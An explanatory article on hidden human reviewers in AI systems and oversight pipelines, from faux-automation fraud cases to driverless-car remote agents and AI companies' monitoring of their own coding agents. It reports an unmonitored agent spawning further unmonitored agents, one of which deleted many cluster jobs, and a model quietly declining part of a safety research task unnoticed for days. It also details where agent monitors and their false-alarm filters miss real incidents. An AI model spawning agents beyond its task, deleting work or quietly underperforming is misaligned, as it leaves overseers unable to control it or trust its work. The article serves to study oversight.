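# Hidden human reviewers in automated AI oversight

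## What a hidden human reviewer is

A hidden human reviewer is a person who checks, corrects or decides cases in a system that its users or auditors believe is automatic. These reviewers read chatbot conversations, listen to voice-assistant recordings and rule on social-media posts. They work within an oversight pipeline, the series of steps from an AI system's output, through automatic filters, to a decision or action on it. Anyone who relies on that pipeline to stop harm relies partly on these reviewers, often unknowingly.

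### One flagged conversation

Suppose a man spends several evenings telling ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about a former manager he hates. He asks when office car parks usually empty, and two days later he asks how far a certain rifle can shoot. No single message would be very alarming. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens to conversations like this.

Software screens the conversations first. OpenAI runs classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "threat"), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material. When one of these tools detects a signal, it flags the conversation or the whole account for further attention.

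The flagged conversation then goes into a queue for a human reviewer. OpenAI's earlier post *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a "small team" that knows the company's usage policies and has the authority to ban accounts. The reviewer reads the flagged passage, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The man may be writing a thriller, and OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may detect a signal but miss the intent or nuance.

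The reviewer can dismiss the case or lower its priority. If the reviewer finds a serious breach of the rules, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately and close the user's other accounts. More worrying cases go to a deeper investigation, where staff grade the risk against structured criteria and can consult mental-health and behavioural experts. If they conclude that the danger to other people is imminent and credible, OpenAI notifies the police. A banned user can appeal to OpenAI.

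Part of the system runs without people. OpenAI's classifiers automatically block certain replies, such as text about self-harm that ChatGPT's training should have prevented. But a person decides whether to call the police. Users see only the software's replies and, in some cases, that their account has been closed, not the classifiers or reviewers involved.

### Appearance and fact

Debates about automation usually focus on whether a person is "in the loop", meaning that somebody can still influence the outcome. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) added the separate question of whether a person appears to be in the loop. The two answers can combine in any way, so there are four possible cases.

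| | A person is involved | No person is involved |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to be involved** | Manifest humanity: a doctor diagnoses with the help of imaging software | Skeuomorphic humanity: a chatbot passes for a human agent |
| **No person appears to be involved** | Faux automation: a remote driver steers a robot that seems to steer itself | Full automation: a lottery draw |

Hidden reviewers are a form of faux automation. Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* traces the practice to the early 1770s, when Wolfgang von Kempelen exhibited the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. Amazon later gave the same name to a platform where companies pay online workers to do small tasks.

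Brennan-Marquez and colleagues count a person as "involved" if a machine does the initial sorting and the person then has some meaningful influence over particular cases. Writing the code or labelling the training data does not count. The reviewer who reads the man's conversation easily meets this standard, but one of their own examples meets it less clearly. Amazon technicians listened to recordings from Alexa, the company's voice assistant, to improve it, but they received each recording only after the device had answered. The technicians were hidden, but a check that comes after the answer cannot protect the user in that case.

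Apart from lost privacy and badly treated workers, the main harm that Brennan-Marquez and colleagues see in faux automation is that it misdirects complaints. Users who believe that software moderates a platform will blame the software for a bad removal, even if a person made the mistake and more automation might fix the problem. An auditor can make the opposite error by crediting a filter with catches that reviewers made, and will then expect the filter to do just as well after the company has halved the review team.

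In the reverse case, a human signs off on a decision made by a machine. Designers use "skeuomorphic" for a feature kept after it has lost its function, like the shutter click of a phone camera, and Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also apply the word to human clerks who have no power to depart from the rule. In 2023, ProPublica reported an extreme case at the US health insurer Cigna, where an algorithm flagged mismatches between diagnoses and procedures and company doctors signed the resulting denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors denied claims without examining them.

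A reviewer can make real decisions in some cases and only sign off on the machine's decisions in others, all within one process. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, looked at employers who use automated recruitment tools and found that most thought their managers were making the decisions. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager reads the applications that the tool has marked green, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them, so the tool in effect decides the red applications.

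The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (automated decision-making), contains a usable test. The reviewer has to review the decision before it takes effect, have the authority and discretion to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and weigh the relevant data. This has to happen in every case, so spot checks are not enough. Cigna's doctors, as ProPublica described them, would fail this test even though they had the training and presumably the formal authority.

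The same pipeline can fall into both mismatched cells, because different people can see it differently. The man who lost his account thinks the system is automatic, while a regulator who has read that trained personnel assess flagged conversations thinks it relies on human judgement. If the reviewers merely click through their queue, both are wrong, because a person was involved but didn't exercise judgement. OpenAI's two posts contain no figures that would let an outsider tell whether this is happening.

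### Four degrees of concealment

Some companies deny that people are involved at all. In an April 2025 announcement, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accused the founder of the shopping app nate of making this denial to investors. The accusation comes from an indictment and is not a court finding.

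A company can hide human reviewers by not mentioning them, which is easier than lying about them. Users then assume that the product is fully automated, which suits the company. Amazon had not made clear to Alexa users that technicians listened to some of their recordings before journalists reported it in 2019.

A company can also mention human review only in small print. Meta advertised its camera-equipped smart glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you". Under its terms, quoted in PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026), Meta may review users' interactions with its AI, and this review "can be automated or manual (human)". In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers published interviews with workers at a Kenyan contractor who described viewing intimate footage from the glasses. In a lawsuit that followed, the plaintiffs allege that the privacy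 marketing concealed a human-review pipeline. Hong's *‘Feeding the beast’* (2026) reports that Meta disputes the allegations and says that it, like many other companies, reviews such data to improve its products. No court had ruled on the claims by September 2026.

The plaintiffs widened the suit on August 31 to cover bystanders whom the glasses had filmed but who had never bought a pair. Small print can inform only the person who accepts the terms, a limit that applies well beyond this case. The Meta case shows little about the quality of oversight, because the plaintiffs say the workers were labelling material for AI development and were not deciding anything about the wearer.

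OpenAI's post of April 2026 is an example of the mildest degree, disclosure without performance figures. Readers learn that trained people assess flagged conversations, what they look at and what may follow, but not how many conversations the software flags, how many people read them, how long they take or how often they are wrong. Open disclosure differs from small print partly in how prominent it is. Al-Sibai, a journalist at the news site Futurism, complained that OpenAI had buried its 2025 disclosure in the middle of a long post about mental health. Moving from small print to open disclosure makes a large difference to a user worried about privacy, but very little to somebody who wants to know whether the check works.

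### Preparing, verifying, impersonating

Review is only one kind of hidden labour. In *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) identified three roles in AI for "micro-workers", who complete small online tasks for small payments. They drew on 908 questionnaires from a French platform, interviews with workers, and disclosures by platforms and their clients, mostly from 2017 and 2018.

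Preparation comes before a system runs. Workers record sentences to train a voice assistant, or outline the tomatoes in photographs of salad. Verification comes after the system has produced something. One interviewee, "J.", spent six months checking a virtual assistant's transcripts against recordings a few seconds long. She corrected mistakes and tagged noises that might explain them, and the users did not know about her. Impersonation happens between these two stages, when a person does some or all of the work that the customer attributes to the algorithm.

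The researchers expected to find only preparation. They learned about impersonation from people in the industry, and about verification from workers who described their days. According to Tubaro and colleagues, platforms advertise preparation as their core service and say little about the rest, partly because customers may feel deceived if they find that an automated product is partly handmade. Outsiders are therefore least likely to hear about the two roles in which people handle live output.

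The roles overlap. The founders of Julie Desk, a French scheduling assistant, answered every request by hand for eight months before they had an algorithm, which is impersonation. Later the software drafted the replies, and operators corrected about a fifth of them and approved every reply before it was sent. This is verification, although a customer whose meeting an operator had just rearranged might not see the difference. The hidden reviewers who matter for oversight are mostly verifiers, but they become impersonators when the filter does so little that they are in effect the system.

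Researchers disagree about whether this labour is temporary. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues treat faux automation largely as a stopgap that developers use until full automation arrives. Tubaro and colleagues expect verification to last, since every new product and every new group of users brings new outputs to check. Their fieldwork predates today's chatbots, so it cannot settle the question. But in 2026 OpenAI, whose software is far more capable than anything they studied, describes people working at the verification stage, which somewhat supports their view.

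### Counting errors

Knowing that a reviewer exists is of limited use unless you also know how often the reviewer and the automatic filter upstream make mistakes. Suppose that, of 1,000 conversations, 20 are truly harmful and the filter flags 65.

| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly harmful** | 16 (caught) | 4 (misses) | 20 |
| **Harmless** | 49 (false alarms) | 931 (correctly passed) | 980 |
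| **Total** | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The catch rate is the share of harmful items that the filter detects, here 16 of 20, or 80%. A miss is a harmful item passed as harmless, and a false alarm is a harmless item treated as harmful. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. About three in four conversations that reach the reviewer are harmless, even though the filter flags only 5% of harmless conversations.

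Accuracy is a poor measure of a filter when harm is rare. This filter classifies 947 of the 1,000 conversations correctly, but one that never flagged anything would classify 980 correctly while missing all 20 harmful ones.

Precision also depends on the base rate, which the filter's designers do not control. Suppose only 2 conversations in 1,000 are harmful and the filter works as before. It will still flag about 50 harmless conversations, but on average only 1.6 harmful ones. Precision drops to roughly 3%, so the reviewer reads about 30 false alarms for every real case.

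The same terms apply to the reviewer, but they are calculated over the queue instead of all 1,000 conversations. A reviewer who dismisses 4 of the 16 harmful conversations in the original queue has a catch rate of 75%. The pipeline as a whole has caught 12 of 20, or 60%, because the filter didn't flag the other 4 harmful conversations and the reviewer never saw them.

The filter's precision is easier to estimate than its catch rate. A company can estimate precision from its reviewers' verdicts, if those verdicts are sound. To estimate the catch rate, someone has to search the 935 conversations that the filter passed, where about one conversation is harmful for every 230 harmless ones.

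These counts all assume that somebody can eventually tell which items were harmful. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided, for instance by having another AI system point out flaws in an answer. The human judge is the person whose verdict such a method uses to train or approve a system. The judge does the reviewer's job on cases where it may not be possible to determine the right answer.

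## Services sold as automatic that people were running

Companies that combine software with hidden labour usually divide the work by confidence score, a number the software gives each answer that is meant to show how likely the answer is to be right. Answers that score above a threshold set by the company go straight to the customer, and a person checks or replaces the rest. The customer usually can't tell whether software or a person produced the result.

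### One result, two sources

A hypothetical app reads photographed receipts and receives 1,000 in an ordinary hour. The software scores 800 above the threshold and reads 98% of those correctly. Staff handle the other 200 and get 95% right, while the software alone would get only 60% right. Staff can process at most 200 receipts an hour, and the company sends out the software's best guess for any they don't reach.

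| | Receipts | Below the threshold | Handled by staff | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 97.4% |
| No staff | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 90.4% |
| Twice the volume | 2,000 | 400 | 200 | 93.9% |
| Same volume, harder receipts | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 89.8% |

The software is the same in every row. A customer who tests the app in an ordinary hour measures the combined accuracy of the software and the staff, 97.4%, and has no reason to expect it to change. But the error rate more than doubles when volume doubles, and roughly quadruples when a new receipt layout makes twice as many receipts hard to read. A company could protect its accuracy by letting the queue grow, but customers would wait longer.

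Of the 26 errors in the ordinary hour, 16 are receipts that the software misread with high confidence. Extra staff would not fix these, because no person sees them.

### Automation rates near zero

The shopping app Nate allegedly automated almost none of its orders. Prosecutors have charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud, and the US securities regulator has filed a parallel civil complaint (SEC, 2025). According to the complaint, an investor asked Saniger in February 2020 how often a person had to step in, and he replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. The complaint alleges that contract workers, mainly in the Philippines, were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time, and that an employee told Saniger in June 2021 that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

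Investors tried the product, but the SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those people's orders promptly. If so, investors who placed test orders got better service than ordinary customers did. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Saniger also restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and called the data a trade secret, which would have made it hard for employees to correct investors' impression of the product.

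The arrangement was also vulnerable to local disruption. According to the indictment, as quoted by PhilSTAR Life, a natural disaster in the Philippines in October 2021 caused a backlog of purchases. Saniger allegedly responded by having an employee set up a second call centre in Romania. An investor who believed the automation figure would not have expected the disaster to delay orders.

Saniger has pleaded not guilty. *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes the case as the first over false AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement. As of June 2026, the criminal court had scheduled a status conference for November 5.

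*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an SEC order that the company settled without admitting or denying the findings, describes how Presto sold a voice-ordering system for restaurant drive-throughs that relied on people to enter orders. Presto told investors that the product eliminated "human order taking" and reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but those rates counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In the first version built on Presto's own technology, software turned the driver's speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order. In a more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, workers still entered about 70% of orders.

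Some of Presto's executives saw the problem, and in January 2023 one objected that the company was advertising 95% accuracy while the AI was doing "NONE of the work". Presto explained the workers' role in public filings only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. Even by its own narrow definition, the average non-intervention rate it then reported across the restaurants using its technology was 85%.

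The 70% figure may overstate how often the AI needed help, because it counts how often people stepped in. Presto's later chief executive, Lefevre, told Restaurant Business (*Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*) that agents intervened too readily and so kept the AI from learning from unusual orders. Lefevre had a commercial reason to think so, but the point is fair. Presto tested the idea by removing the agents at some restaurants, and warned them that the system would probably do worse at first.

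### Three stories that need care

Amazon's Just Walk Out lets shoppers take goods from a shelf and leave, while cameras and sensors work out the bill. The best-known figures about it come from the news site The Information, which reported that about 1,000 workers in India evaluated purchases by hand and had to review 700 of every 1,000 transactions, according to ABI Research's *Amazon Dumps "Just Walk Out"*. Many people took this to mean that the workers were watching shoppers live.

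Amazon said it was "erroneous" and "untrue" that its Just Walk Out system relied on people "watching from afar", according to the trade-press article *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*. The same article suggests that the workers were probably reviewing video afterwards to check the bills. Amazon did not deny having human reviewers, and said in a statement quoted in Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon hits back at media reports* that they are common wherever an AI system "places a high value on accuracy". It also told reporters in April 2024 that staff validated only the small minority of shopping visits in which the software could not confidently determine the purchases.

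Both 70% and "a small minority" could be true if most of the 700 reviews served to label video for training and only a few settled a customer's bill, but Amazon has not published the figures needed to check this. It is also unclear whether the cost of reviewers ended the system's use in Amazon's US grocery stores. Del Rey (2024) reported in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech* that Dilip Kumar, one of the inventors, considered the popular theory of its demise "overblown". Amazon was still expanding the system in smaller shops run by other companies.

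Expensify, an expense-reporting app, told customers that its SmartScan technology read their receipts. In 2017, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform noticed that they were transcribing some of these receipts, including taxi receipts with passengers' names and addresses. Expensify acknowledged that people transcribed some receipts and said the Mechanical Turk work was a test of a new feature. This is a simple case of dividing labour by confidence, with software handling high-confidence readings and people handling the rest. The complaints were about privacy, and nobody showed that the workers transcribed badly.

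Builder.ai's AI assistant, Natasha, was probably real software, although posts and news articles claimed when the London start-up collapsed in May 2025 that it had been 700 engineers in India. Gergely Orosz, who writes the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, spoke to former employees and disputed the claim in June 2025. They said that Natasha was built on language models and that the many outside developers were writing customers' apps, as they would at any software agency. There is better evidence that the company exaggerated its use of AI, which The Wall Street Journal had reported as early as 2019.

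### Sales claims and safety claims

The SEC has brought these cases under ordinary securities law, which forbids misleading investors. Quinn Emanuel lists two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 in 2024 for claiming AI capabilities that the SEC found they did not have. Under this law, whether the company told investors the truth about its technology matters far more than how well the hidden workers did their job.

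The workers in the Philippines may have been the most reliable part of Presto's food-ordering system. In January 2022 a Presto executive wrote that accuracy could reach "95% or more with humans", and the company planned to switch to its own technology only once its human operation was good enough.

The Nate and Presto cases show that a company can publish a precise automation rate that leaves out most of the people involved, and that a customer's own test may not reveal this. They are poor evidence that hidden reviewers make a service unsafe. A safety figure calculated the same way, such as the catch rate of a supposedly automatic filter, would hide how much the protection depends on staffing. That is an inference, since neither case measured harm that got past a check. The reviewers AI companies employ to read flagged conversations are more relevant to safety, as are two services in which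 a wrong answer can lead to an arrest or a crash.

### Reviewers who can overrule the machine

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that alerts police to gunfire in more than 140 American cities. An algorithm classifies each loud noise. According to an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, employees then listen to every potential gunshot the sensors detect, so they review a sound even when the algorithm classifies it with high confidence.

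The company had argued in court for more than a year that its confidential operations document was a trade secret, but the Associated Press obtained it. Under the document's guidelines, reviewers classify a sound in less than a minute and may overrule the algorithm. They consider, among other things, whether the sound has the cadence of gunfire and whether its visual pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree". The company said in 2021 that reviewers disagreed with the algorithm about 10% of the time.

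In 2020 ShotSpotter's algorithm classified a noise in Chicago as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer quickly relabelled it as a gunshot. Prosecutors used the data in charging Michael Williams with murder. He spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence. The dismissal does not show that the reviewer was wrong about the sound.

ShotSpotter replied that human review adds accuracy, and cited a 97% accuracy rate verified by an analytics firm it had commissioned. That rate covers the algorithm and reviewers together, but combined with the 10% reversal rate it gives a rough idea of what each contributes. If both figures describe the same sounds, and each sound either is gunfire or is not, then a 3% error rate in the final labels means that at most 3 of every 10 reversals were mistakes and at least 7 corrected the algorithm. The algorithm alone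 would then have been right between 87% and 93% of the time, so the reviewers helped.

That conclusion depends on the 97% figure being accurate, and it is hard to see how anyone could know the true source of every bang. In *SoundThinking’s Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, a law-review article that uses the company's newer name, Max (2023) argues that the whole method remains untested. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist, told the Associated Press that he did not know whether the system would perform better with a reviewer than alone, and that the company should run the validation to find out. Morrison had co-written a study in which software identified voices better than every human listener did, though that result may not apply to gunshots.

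The company added its own hidden reviewers in 2011 because the system sometimes produced false alarms. Before then, it had relied on its customers, emergency dispatchers and police, to review each potential gunshot.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless cars also send some uncertain cases to people. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about the remote staff who advise their vehicles. All seven refused to disclose how often these staff step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Most of the companies said their staff can only give advice, but Tesla's operators can also take control and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

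The robotaxi company Waymo gave the most useful numbers. In its letter to Markey, it reported about 70 agents on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. The cars make more than 400,000 paid trips a week. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock supplies 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes per trip even if they are never idle. The cars must therefore be doing nearly all of the driving, which makes Waymo very different from Nate.

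Two minutes could still include a critical moment. Waymo calls the number of requests "not material" to judging its software, because the cars resolve the vast majority themselves before an agent answers. That is a good reason to also publish how many requests agents answer, but the company treats the detailed data as a trade secret.

The companies mainly reassure people that the car stays in control and can reject bad advice. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Markey's office, which had raised concerns about whether Waymo's overseas staff held US driving licences, wondered whether this agent had one,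 but the agent was in Michigan. The more general problem is that a car requests help when its software has low confidence, and the same software then has to detect that the answer is wrong.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 led many Waymo cars to ask for human help around the same time. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the spike in requests created a backlog, and in some cases the delayed answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Staffing that suited an ordinary day was too small when signals went dark along several major roads at once.

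Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck must remain safe even if no specialist responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway. This protects against slow responses, but a vehicle that stops safely can still block traffic if it has nowhere to pull over. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more of them, moves work to another centre or reduces demand by taking robotaxis out of service.

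## Where people review AI output inside AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both have people read what their AI systems write. Some look for users who are dangerous or in distress. Others check on the companies' own agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as writing and running code on their own. The largest known group rates replies so that the companies can train better models.

| | Input | Filter | Reader | What the reader can do |
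|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse and distress** | Users' conversations and accounts | Classifiers and other detection software | Trained reviewers | Dismiss the case, ban the user, or escalate, which can lead to a call to the police |
| **The company's own agents** | Transcripts of the agents' work | A monitoring model, sometimes followed by a second model that removes false alarms | Company staff, at Anthropic AI safety researchers | Investigate or escalate |
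| **Rating for training** | Users' prompts and a set of possible replies | Software that removes personal information | Outside contractors | Rate and criticise the replies, or escalate a safety concern |

### Misuse and distress

OpenAI's reviewers sometimes have to decide whether to call the police about people who have not said they plan to commit a crime. The man in the earlier example asked about a car park and a rifle, but he never said he meant to shoot his former manager. OpenAI says its criteria for notifying the police are flexible because a user planning violence may not explicitly discuss the target, means and timing. If reviewers needed all three, they could dismiss the man's case quickly. Without such a rule, they can catch more people like him, but they will probably also report more harmless users, such as thriller writers.

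A reviewer's judgement can also lead OpenAI to warn a parent. Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's, and in rare cases OpenAI notifies them if its software and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The parents cannot read the conversations, and OpenAI tells them only what they need to know to support the teenager's safety.

The number of reviewers limits how many conversations the software can usefully flag. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) put the number of ChatGPT users at more than 900 million. If the software flagged one user in 100,000 each week, reviewers would receive 9,000 cases, which at ten minutes per case would occupy about 38 full-time reviewers. At one user in 10,000, the work would require 375 reviewers. These rates are invented, but a "small team", as OpenAI described its reviewers in 2025, can keep up only if the software flags very few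 people. The threshold for a flag may therefore depend partly on the number of reviewers, as well as on how dangerous a conversation looks.

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Users won about 10.6% of appeals, but this doesn't show what share of all bans were wrong, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. Wrong bans are probably more common among the appeals than among the rest, since somebody who needs Claude for work and has done nothing wrong has a strong reason to appeal, while a spammer with a thousand accounts can just open more.

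Dividing 42,000 by 11.4 million gives 0.4%, but that figure is right only if every ban without an appeal was correct. Some wrongly banned users give up, or never learn that they can appeal. If 1% of the 11 million bans without an appeal were mistakes, Anthropic wrongly banned about 152,000 accounts, or 1.3%. If 5% were mistakes, the total is about 592,000, or 5.2%. To estimate the real figure, Anthropic would have to re-examine a random sample of those bans. Neither appeals nor such a sample would reveal users who broke the rules and kept their accounts.

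Anthropic does not say whether people or software decide the bans and the appeals. It banned about 63,000 accounts a day, and reviewing each one for a minute would take more than 1,000 hours a day, so software probably makes most of these decisions. There were far fewer appeals, 2,200 a day, and 23 people working eight-hour shifts could read them all at five minutes each.

Over the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. Hash-matching against known abuse material produced 12,614 of them. Only 193 fell into a category that includes grooming and imminent risk to a child, where context matters more and a human reader can probably add more.

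### The companies' own agents

OpenAI said in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model, and it had access to all of an agent's inputs, actions and written reasoning. More serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

Software reads 99.9% of the traffic, and people must be reading far less. Half an hour is quick for human review, but an agent can delete a folder in a second. A reviewer who arrives 30 minutes later can stop the agent from continuing and help repair the damage, but will often be too late to prevent it.

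Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company narrowed about 10,000 flags a week down to what one person could read. The flags came from a supervisor model, Claude Opus 4.5. For over 90% of employees, it checked at least a tenth of the code edits and commands made by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It also looked back at earlier actions in the same session, so it saw more than a tenth of all actions.

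Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then discarded flags that resembled common false alarms. A tool built on the same model summarised the remaining transcripts recursively, which means that it condensed its own summaries into shorter ones. Finally, a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. (Anthropic employees also approve many of an agent's commands as they work, though the company considers this check weak.)

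Twenty transcripts is one for every 500 flags. That could be a sensible use of a researcher's time if nearly all the flags are false alarms, but it makes the researcher depend heavily on the software in between. If a transcript's summary omits the one worrying command, the researcher has no reason to open the transcript.

Anthropic had tested the supervisor but not the filter that came after it. The supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks, 98% and 100% of two smaller sets from outside researchers, and all five real transcripts that Anthropic had edited to include misbehaviour. These are good results for the first step, but the catch rate of the whole pipeline was unknown because nobody had measured how many of the caught cases the filter discarded.

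The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quoted newer figures from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August. By then researchers were reading about 50 transcripts a week, more than twice as many as in February. Anthropic ran two monitors on most employees' use of its models:

- One monitor read only what the model wrote. It covered all output with extended reasoning from the most common agent tools, and 5% of such output elsewhere if there were signs that the model was using tools.
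- The other monitor read the prompts as well. It covered everything that the output monitor had flagged, and a quarter of the cases in which a common coding tool might take an action with real consequences. Of other traffic with signs of tool use, it covered 0.2%.

Anthropic had also tested the second stage by August. According to thezvi, it reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185. That would reduce February's 10,000 weekly flags to about 54, close to the number of transcripts that researchers now read. But in two cases the second stage also discarded most of the real problems that the first stage had caught. If the monitor catches 91% of harmful actions and the second stage keeps 40% of those, researchers can see at most 36% of all harmful actions.

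A catch rate of 36% is less alarming if an agent misbehaves repeatedly. If that rate applies independently to each incident, the chance of catching at least one of five is 89%. thezvi makes a similar point, and considers random losses worrying but probably tolerable. The greater danger is that the filter discards the same kind of incident every time, which would make five incidents no easier to catch than one.

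The security blog ai.rud.is reported in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that a staff member of METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's monitoring pipeline. The tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. METR's later assessment was much more limited. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing.

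According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, check the company's draft against internal documents, Slack channels and code. The check took 24 minutes. The model wrote that the draft was largely faithful but that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. For this review, the model had access to internal records that the human reviewers from METR did not have.

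People may also be doing less of the code review at Anthropic. In a February report, the company said that people reviewed code before it entered its shared codebases, and listed this review among its safeguards. Claude now writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's products, and thezvi took the August report to imply that people no longer do most of the reviewing. If this is right, the safeguard largely disappeared in about six months, and someone who had read only the February report would still be relying on it.

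In one incident described by ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an unmonitored agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other unmonitored agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs running on the cluster. The deletion led to the agents' discovery. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

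People reading AI output sometimes notice behavior that monitoring misses. In one safety experiment, Anthropic asked Claude to help invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave. Claude was willing to improve existing methods but avoided inventing new ones. Staff discovered this three days later, when they went through the experiment's notebook by hand.

### Rating for training

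OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, and sometimes whole conversations, in an operation called Project Lily. Cox, a journalist at 404 Media, based his account on leaked instruction guides, internal messages and prompts.

A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and criticises several replies written by ChatGPT. According to the guides, replies should be helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm". Contractors are also helping to train ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human.

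The dashboard does not show usernames, and OpenAI first runs conversations through software called Privacy Filter to remove personal details, though it acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes. Contractors sometimes also see a summary of the user's "memories", which can include where the person lives and what they have used ChatGPT for. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote to itself, so they presumably did not expect a stranger to read it.

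This work is separate from OpenAI's review of dangerous users, although contractors are told to escalate tasks that raise safety concerns. A contractor who reads a threat cannot tell from the dashboard who made it, and would have to rely on somebody at OpenAI to trace the account. The contractors mainly influence future models. If many of them prefer the same bad kind of answer, training can spread it to every user, whereas a misuse reviewer's mistake may close one account.

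Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

### Eleven months of missing flags

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's platforms for collecting human feedback ran without the classifiers the company uses to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reported that a software setting meant only for internal use had turned the classifiers off for all traffic on the platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

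The same setting also turned off logging. Normally the classifiers would have blocked a dangerous exchange and recorded it for someone to examine. On these platforms they did neither, and suspicious traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Reviewers could not notice the problem from their queue, because a platform that sends no flags looks the same as one with no misuse.

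Outside vendors had vetted the people with access, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated people who might want such a weapon. Most of the workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating fixed answers. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for instance in red-teaming, where workers try to get harmful answers out of a model.

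After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review everything people had typed on the platforms in those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read all of the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

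Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. This is a reasonable argument if building a weapon requires help over weeks. The review is weaker evidence, because staff read only 92 transcripts and relied on Sonnet 5 to flag the right ones. They also read least among the red-teaming transcripts, where a malicious worker would have had the best cover. If one of those 378 transcripts had been a real attempt to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have had only an 8% chance of including it.

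The discovery also led Anthropic to raise the risk level in its February assessment from "very low" to "low", and to say that similar problems it does not know about are now more likely. It had published that assessment while the classifiers were still off, and had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

Anthropic learned of another problem on the same platforms from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of the tip, an impressive response time that doesn't include the period before the tip.

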